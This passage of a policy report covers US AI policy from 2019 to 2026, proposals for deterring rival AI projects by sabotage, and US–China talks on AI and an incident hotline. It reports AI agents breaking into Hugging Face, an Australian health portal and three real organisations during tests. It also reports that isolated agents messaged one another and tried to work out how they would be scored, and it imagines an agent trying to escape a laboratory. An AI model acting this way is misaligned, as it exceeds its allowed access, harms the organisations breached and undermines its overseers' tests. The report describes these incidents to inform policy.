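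Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so even sabotage by computer could carry a risk of nuclear war. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to that one. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would reply that sabotaging a handful of the largest data centres might be enough. Whether it would be probably depends on how widely companies have spread their training across data centres by then.

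Keeping the retaliation limited would be difficult too. Escalating slowly gives both sides time to stop and negotiate, and putting data centres in remote places would reduce deaths. But data centres used for AI may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so the victim could see an attack on an AI project as the start of a wider war. The two governments would also disagree about who had started the conflict. RAND's critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as self-defence against a country seeking total dominance.

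Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and raising or lowering each by ten points would change the result to 39 or 15 per cent.

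Much of this depends on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every missile before the country that owned them noticed. If that is right, China could still protect itself after losing the race, so it would have less reason to risk a war to avoid losing.

### Other proposals and official policy

MIRI's essay would keep the threat but draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor these activities more easily, but they would have to give up or delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, as they would under the draft treaty that Abecassis later helped to write.

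RAND researchers have suggested making countries less vulnerable to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to disperse and protect its own projects so that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what kept the Cold War stable. It recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient and improving defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

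Both plans follow the logic of second-strike forces more closely than MAIM does. They would make arms control harder, because chips that a government has hidden and dispersed are more difficult for inspectors to count. Resilience against a Chinese attack also does little to stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

No government has publicly adopted MAIM. The Center for AI Safety campaigns for policymakers to implement it, and Hendrycks says national security officials have been receptive, though he is not a neutral source. Mazarr finds little sign that the American or Chinese government thinks in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Each country's intelligence agencies may well have secretly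 prepared ways to disrupt the other's data centres, but such plans cannot deter a rival that does not know about them.

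## The American response to AI, 2019–2026

A president can secretly order the sabotage of a foreign AI project, but lasting rules for American AI companies would need an act of Congress. Congress has been looking for a common AI policy since 2019. By early December 2026, it had funded new chip factories, and leaders of both parties wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on the safety of frontier AI.

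### Agreement about competing

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence began work in March 2019. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, chaired it, and members of Congress from both parties chose most of its 15 commissioners. That November, the commissioners published principles they all agreed on, the first being that American leadership in AI is a national security priority. In their final report, in March 2021, they asked Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

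The commissioners agreed mainly on the need to compete. Several were executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which stood to sell the government much of what the commission wanted it to buy. Congress was also more willing to praise the commission's proposals than to fund them. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, and three colleagues from both parties called for the same $32 billion a year, and Congress again approved far less.

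Chips were the exception. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for making and researching semiconductors in the United States, and 17 Republican senators voted for it. In March 2025 Trump called the law "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress kept it, probably in part because companies were already building factories, some of them in Republican states. In August 2025 his administration used money from the law to buy about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

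In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign long contracts with AI and data-centre companies and give their orders priority over other customers'. Critics pointed out that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

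Some of those critics preferred the Apollo programme as a model. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both contests with an enemy, but the army hid the first even from most of Congress, while NASA announced its goal and had its failures in public. In 1963 Kennedy even offered the Soviet Union a joint trip to the moon. An Apollo programme for AI could likewise pursue something other countries need not fear, such as medical research or safer AI systems. It would also be expensive. At its peak, NASA took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

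Congress has funded neither project, but Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 borrows from both. Trump compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its stated aim is scientific discovery. The Energy Department will combine its supercomputers and research data in one platform, where scientists can train models and use AI agents to work on problems in fields such as energy and biotechnology. The order could not provide new money because only Congress can appropriate it.

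Presidents of both parties relied on companies' promises about AI safety. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 and Apple joined them a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures, most of them meant to speed up innovation, build data centres and export American AI. It also included some safety work, including government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

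### Voluntary review before release

In the spring of 2026 the administration became more worried about frontier models. Mondaq attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing. He said he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

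He signed a revised order on 2 June, asking developers to give federal agencies their most advanced models for review 30 days before release. Mitchell regards the order as a retreat, while Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as similar to the May draft. By both accounts, the review is voluntary. The order doesn't require a licence for release, so an agency that found a dangerous flaw would have to persuade the company to delay.

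Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law for frontier AI. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the same subjects. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act.

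### The breach and the companies' appeals

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks earlier. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the breach and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. At the end of July, Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

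OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

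The appeal makes sense if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows alone loses customers and staff to the others. A law could hold all American companies to the same pace, but it could not bind Chinese companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Trump has used that point to argue against a slowdown. In September, Trump said AI needed only one guardrail, a strong and smart president.

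### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump signed the voluntary accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord consists largely of measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but does not rule out later regulation.

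The accord was vague until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for these controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises are more useful than a general pledge to behave responsibly because a missed deadline would be easy to notice. But each company hires its own auditor, and the government cannot penalise a company that misses a deadline.

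On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members also include Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). In mid-October the Force started a 120-day clock, which will run out in February, and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

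The Force has the president's attention, which a new agency might lack. The drawback is that the president also wants AI to advance quickly. In November, officials at the federal centre that tests AI models, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, turned out to be reporting informally to a White House office at that office's request, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions for misuse of AI and to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

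### What voters want

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. They asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent chose too fast and only 8 per cent too slow. The first group included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The survey also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI:

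| Aim | Adults who call it extremely or very important | Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Protect American workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Promote innovation | About half | Similar |
| Limit environmental harm | Most | Democrats rate it higher |
| Grow the economy | Most | Republicans rate it higher |
| Compete with countries such as China | Slightly under half | Republicans rate it higher |

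Republican and Democratic voters therefore agree most about control and jobs, but differ over the rivalry with China. Containment, by contrast, began with both parties agreeing on the adversary.

Neither party has won most voters' trust to act on these worries. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans and 39 per cent trusted neither. The gap between the parties is within the poll's margin of error of 2.9 points.

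CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted to slow AI without stopping it, and that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The country could do both if China also slowed down, or if the American lead were large enough to give up part of it. CBS News also found that views on AI did not closely follow party, which seems at odds with the 22-point gap in the other poll. But this finding was about attitudes to AI in general, and a Republican can share a Democrat's fears about AI and still doubt that slowing it would help.

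### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

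These figures show that voters dislike AI, but not that they chose any particular safety policy. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to data centres as central to several important races. People who live near a data centre worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and a law on testing frontier models would not help with any of these. The Democrats would also probably have gained seats whatever voters thought of AI, because national conditions strongly favoured them (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

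Two groups with money from the technology industry backed opposing sides on AI regulation in the midterm elections. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen supports, spent at least $54 million in favour of light regulation, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains that many of those 41 were in safe seats and had little record on AI, so the higher success rate is weak evidence of the group's influence.

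Leading the Future's best-known victory may have backfired. In June it helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given the group $25 million that year and planned to give the same amount again, but after the Bores race OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that he dropped the plan. The group also cannot rely on every candidate it supports. Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after the group had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

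### Congress and the states

The dispute over whether a federal AI law should override state laws has done more than any other to block one. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A New York AI law takes effect in January 2027. Because a company usually sells the same model in every state, a rule in California or New York can affect the whole country.

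The industry wants a single national standard but has so far failed to get one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the effort. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI rules were "onerous". In March 2026 he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's economist estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that depends on his assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

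The Obernolte–Trahan partnership has been under strain since the election. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that federal law would set a minimum, leaving states free to adopt stronger protections. Lau and colleagues cite reports that she also wants more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

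A compromise on federal preemption of state AI laws is possible. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that everyone on the panel thought AI needed more oversight. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud. He objects to freezing state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, said consistent rules mattered more to him than preemption.

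The new majority needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican representatives, many more than have shown any wish to defy Trump on AI. Congress is also poorly organised to legislate on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because they would lose some of their authority.

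The two parties do work together on narrower matters. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

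### Rules, speed and suspicion

Supporters of federal rules argue that supervision gets harder with every new model. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why models behave as they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the AI companies' work to Russian roulette. The case for federal rules is strongest on incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches, but a company that expects a scandal has a reason to stay quiet, and a legal duty would require it to report too.

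A new group called Irreplaceable goes further and wants to halt all frontier development while Congress writes a good law. It modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which won a House vote in 1983 but never achieved a freeze. That movement called for a mutual, verifiable halt by the superpowers, and an AI halt would have to meet the same conditions to satisfy people who fear China.

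Opponents of regulation reply that China will not wait. Ferguson put the American lead with models like Mythos at six months or more, so a one-year American halt could erase it. This argument is weaker against testing, because a 30-day review delays the sale of a finished model while the company can still use its best model internally and develop the next one. Opponents have a stronger case when they warn about poorly designed rules, because a law takes years to amend and the technology changes within months. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and compute thresholds quickly become outdated.

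People who agree on little else distrust the AI companies. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that would suit it. Anthropic is not a neutral party, since it helps pay for the election of candidates who share its views. But the FRONTIER Act's threshold would spare small competitors and put the burden on companies like Anthropic, which counts against the idea that such rules are meant to suppress competition. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspects the opposite, that executives promise to police themselves to avoid laws. Brockman's donations are some evidence for this. He was paying to elect opponents of strict regulation in the year his company, OpenAI, asked for mandatory rules, although he was spending his own money and his views did not bind the company.

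Both suspicions are reasons for rules that do not depend on the companies' good faith. But METR and others have independently examined some of the incidents, so neither suspicion is a strong reason to ignore what the companies say about the danger.

### Measured against 1946–1958

The early Cold War suggested five conditions for a national consensus. AI policy meets them only in part:

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
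|---|---|
| A named adversary | Both parties distrust China, but much of the public fears the technology and the companies more |
| A partner in the opposition party | Obernolte and Trahan wrote a bill together, then disagreed about changing it |
| A shock | Mythos and the Hugging Face breach produced a voluntary review and a voluntary accord |
| Statutes | The CHIPS Act has survived a change of government. Safety rules come from the states |
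| Public money | Congress has paid for chip factories, but not for AI research on the scale its advisers wanted |

Divided government alone does not explain the gap, because Truman also faced a Congress controlled by the other party when he asked for aid to Greece and Turkey. But Truman was asking Congress to act, and Vandenberg could supply the missing votes. In 2027 a Democratic Congress will be asking Trump to accept rules he has resisted, so it will need his cooperation more than anyone else's.

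The Hugging Face breach has not had the effect of the Korean War. Truman agreed to pay for NSC-68 because of the war, and three years of fighting made it hard for Congress to stop paying. The breach was over in days, killed nobody and had no enemy behind it. Trump responded with a task force and an accord, which is more than he had wanted in May, but he did not ask Congress for a law.

It is too early to say the same about Sputnik. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act eleven months after the satellite was launched, and eleven months from the breach is June 2027. The public is already alarmed, as it was in 1957, and a draft law exists. However, Eisenhower and the Democrats could answer Sputnik by spending on schools and rockets, which gave most people something to like. Safety rules would impose new duties on AI companies, and opponents with tens of millions of dollars to spend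 need only 41 senators to block the rules.

So far, rivalry with China has united the parties mainly on denying it chips. In November Huang admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Lau and colleagues describe how the scandal strengthened demands from both parties for stricter controls. Jeffries and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, both want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. No comparable pair of leaders has agreed on what American companies may build at home. The rivalry mostly discourages domestic limits, because anyone who proposes one has to explain why China would not overtake the United States. Supporters of a law requiring tests and incident reports can answer that it would barely reduce the American lead. Those who want a real slowdown probably have no adequate answer unless Beijing agrees to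 slow down too.

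## Talks on AI between Washington, Beijing and the United Nations, 2023–2026

By early December 2026, China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI with the United States, but it had not agreed to slow its development of AI. The two governments had also promised to set up a direct line for AI incidents. Other countries were discussing AI at the UN and at summits, but neither the UN nor the summits could limit what American or Chinese companies built.

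### From diplomats to trade negotiators

When they met in California in November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, agreed to hold talks on AI. American officials met a team from China's foreign ministry in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American limits on their access to technology. The two delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again for these talks while Biden was president.

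Biden and Xi did agree in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wants software to start a nuclear war, so both could easily make the promise. But two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document with similar language.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could leave that decision to a person and still use AI to detect attacks, and the AI could give that person a false warning, as Soviet satellites did in 1983.

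Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. But a few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to open a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

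Trade negotiators then took charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, held the first session during a round in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai had explained that using the trade teams was practical because they met often and had a fairly stable channel. It also predicted that the talks would turn towards trade and export controls.

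Bessent and He can speak for their presidents, but their departments do not test AI models or command armed forces. In their talks, AI safety also becomes one more item to bargain over, along with tariffs and soybeans. Bessent is offering to cooperate with China, but his department helped write the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which is one of China's main complaints.

### The September texts

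Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published almost identical passages on AI, both of which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
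| **Next meeting** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Direct line** | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

Such close wording suggests that officials negotiated the passage together. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "AI". Neither text defines an incident or requires either country to limit anything. The 1963 agreement on the Moscow–Washington hotline, by contrast, included an annex that specified the circuits and equipment.

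Trump had not wanted a broader agreement. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, said afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

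Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thinks the American lead in AI is real, but small enough for China to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first step was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

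### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent had said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

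Chinese statements were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese embassy in Washington used nearly the same words, and neither statement mentioned military decisions. The United States had not yet published an account of the talks when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

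If Bessent is right, the two countries have gone well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. In February 2026 both had declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. But much depends on what counts as "major" and "involved". An officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets in an hour is involved in each decision but might not catch a mistake. Armed forces also have strong reasons to automate wherever speed matters, as in shooting down drones, and an outsider could rarely tell whether a person or a program chose. A written text could settle some of this, but neither government has published one.

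Trump himself announced the other result on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the promise as "minimum guardrails", which sounds more definite than Trump's own words. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulations for safety and would work on reasonable ones (The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*).

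This was a clear change from September. Yet on the day he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules from international bodies but would accept a private agreement with Xi. Kissinger and Allison recommended private talks of this kind, with scientists advising, but neither government has said who would draft the guardrails.

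It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come on 17 November. Neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned a separate session in the remarks KJZZ and AsiaOne reported after the trip, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

Trump and Xi also held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports agreements on energy and nuclear risks. KJZZ says the nuclear agreement was only to keep discussing how to reduce the risks. Even a stronger declaration might have had little effect. In January 2022 the five original nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks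 later and repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their most urgent business is trade, because their truce on tariffs expires on 10 January 2027. The summit is unlikely to produce AI rules, since the United States is hosting and has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any guardrails would probably have to come from the two leaders' own meeting.

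### What the incident channel lacks

A channel for warnings needs an agreed list of events that trigger a warning. Specialists who spoke to VOA differed on what the list might include. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

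The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's test, because the company is American, but might not meet Chan's. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health portal. Australia is not a party to the channel, so that breach would meet neither test as stated unless it caused serious harm. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them closely, while a high one would exclude most of the incidents that have alarmed people so far.

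Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is better suited to accidents, because a government that has launched an attack will not report it. A denial proves little, since a guilty government would also send one. A government could support its denial with computer logs, but these might reveal how its models work or how its spies operate. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect this kind of information.

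Even for accidents, a government's incentive to report depends on how likely its rival is to discover the incident and mistake it for an attack. Suppose that mistake would do the government 20 times as much harm as the embarrassment and lost secrets that come with reporting. Reporting is then the better choice if the chance of the mistake exceeds 1 in 20. A government whose runaway agent has shut down a foreign hospital should report it at once. But if a company catches an agent trying to escape from its laboratory, the rival will probably never find out, and the government has little reason to report it. The channel may therefore carry few reports of near misses, though these would often be the most useful warnings about what the technology can do.

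A government also has to learn about an incident before it can report it. Triolo says both countries need domestic rules that oblige AI companies to report serious incidents. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, but a model can behave dangerously without breaching a network. California requires the largest AI developers to report serious incidents, but Congress has not passed such a rule. The European Union requires the companies behind the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, so it could have a legal right to hear about an American company's accident when the US federal government does not.

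Companies may not notice incidents in time either. OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so even a perfect hotline would have gone unused in the week before the discovery.

An AI channel between the United States and China would also need people to answer its messages. Triolo recommends dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. According to EconoTimes, the two countries have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

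### Earlier American–Chinese hotlines

Washington and Beijing already have other emergency lines, but China has often chosen not to use them. The two presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, China's leader, Jiang Zemin, did not take President Clinton's call for several days.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane, with 24 crew aboard, made an emergency landing on the island. For hours Chinese officials did not respond to the American embassy's calls. The two countries' 1998 maritime safety agreement did not cover emergencies in progress. China held the crew for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without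 permission.

The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China had already suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries restored military contacts only after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023.

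In these crises the equipment worked, but Chinese leaders had reasons not to talk. They may have needed time to agree on a position, and refusing a call was also a way to show anger. Some Chinese officials believe good emergency communications encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Soviet leaders were more willing to talk. In June 1967, Kosygin himself sent the first crisis message on the hotline.

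China has taken some American calls. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. The closest precedent for the AI channel is the cybercrime hotline that Obama and Xi agreed on in 2015. It was part of regular talks that lapsed during Trump's first term.

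An unanswered call could do more harm in an AI incident than it did over Hainan, where the Americans could wait 11 days, because a runaway agent could spread to thousands of computers overnight. Technical staff who exchange routine reports might be easier to reach than a leader whose every call has political meaning, just as naval officers kept the Incidents at Sea agreement working. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Regular tests of the AI channel, including unannounced ones, would show fairly soon whether China intends to answer.

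### What China wants

Xi regularly says that AI must stay under human control. In September he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The second remark was probably aimed at export controls. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the U.S. Commerce Department's rule on rented chips, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

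There is some evidence that China's concern about human control of AI is sincere. Since 2023 Chinese regulators have required companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment before release, while the American review is voluntary. A safety framework that China published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. But Chinese reviews focus largely on political content, and Chinese companies publish many powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Calling for human control also commits Xi to nothing as long as he does not have to say what China would give up for it.

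China has rejected a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, Chinese officials and state-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to help the United States stay ahead. Trump, in turn, called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Beijing has more reason to be suspicious than Washington, because Amodei's essay also argued for preventing China from becoming the dominant AI power. An equal slowdown today would preserve an American lead while the United States continued to restrict China's access to chips.

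Scientists have found it easier to agree than governments have. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing called for shared limits, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. But they have no treaty negotiation to contribute to, as the scientists at the Pugwash conferences did during the Cold War.

China proposes a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, rather than a slowdown. It would help countries coordinate rules and standards, and give developing countries better access to AI. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, and Xi promoted it at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit. China has offered to host the organisation in Shanghai.

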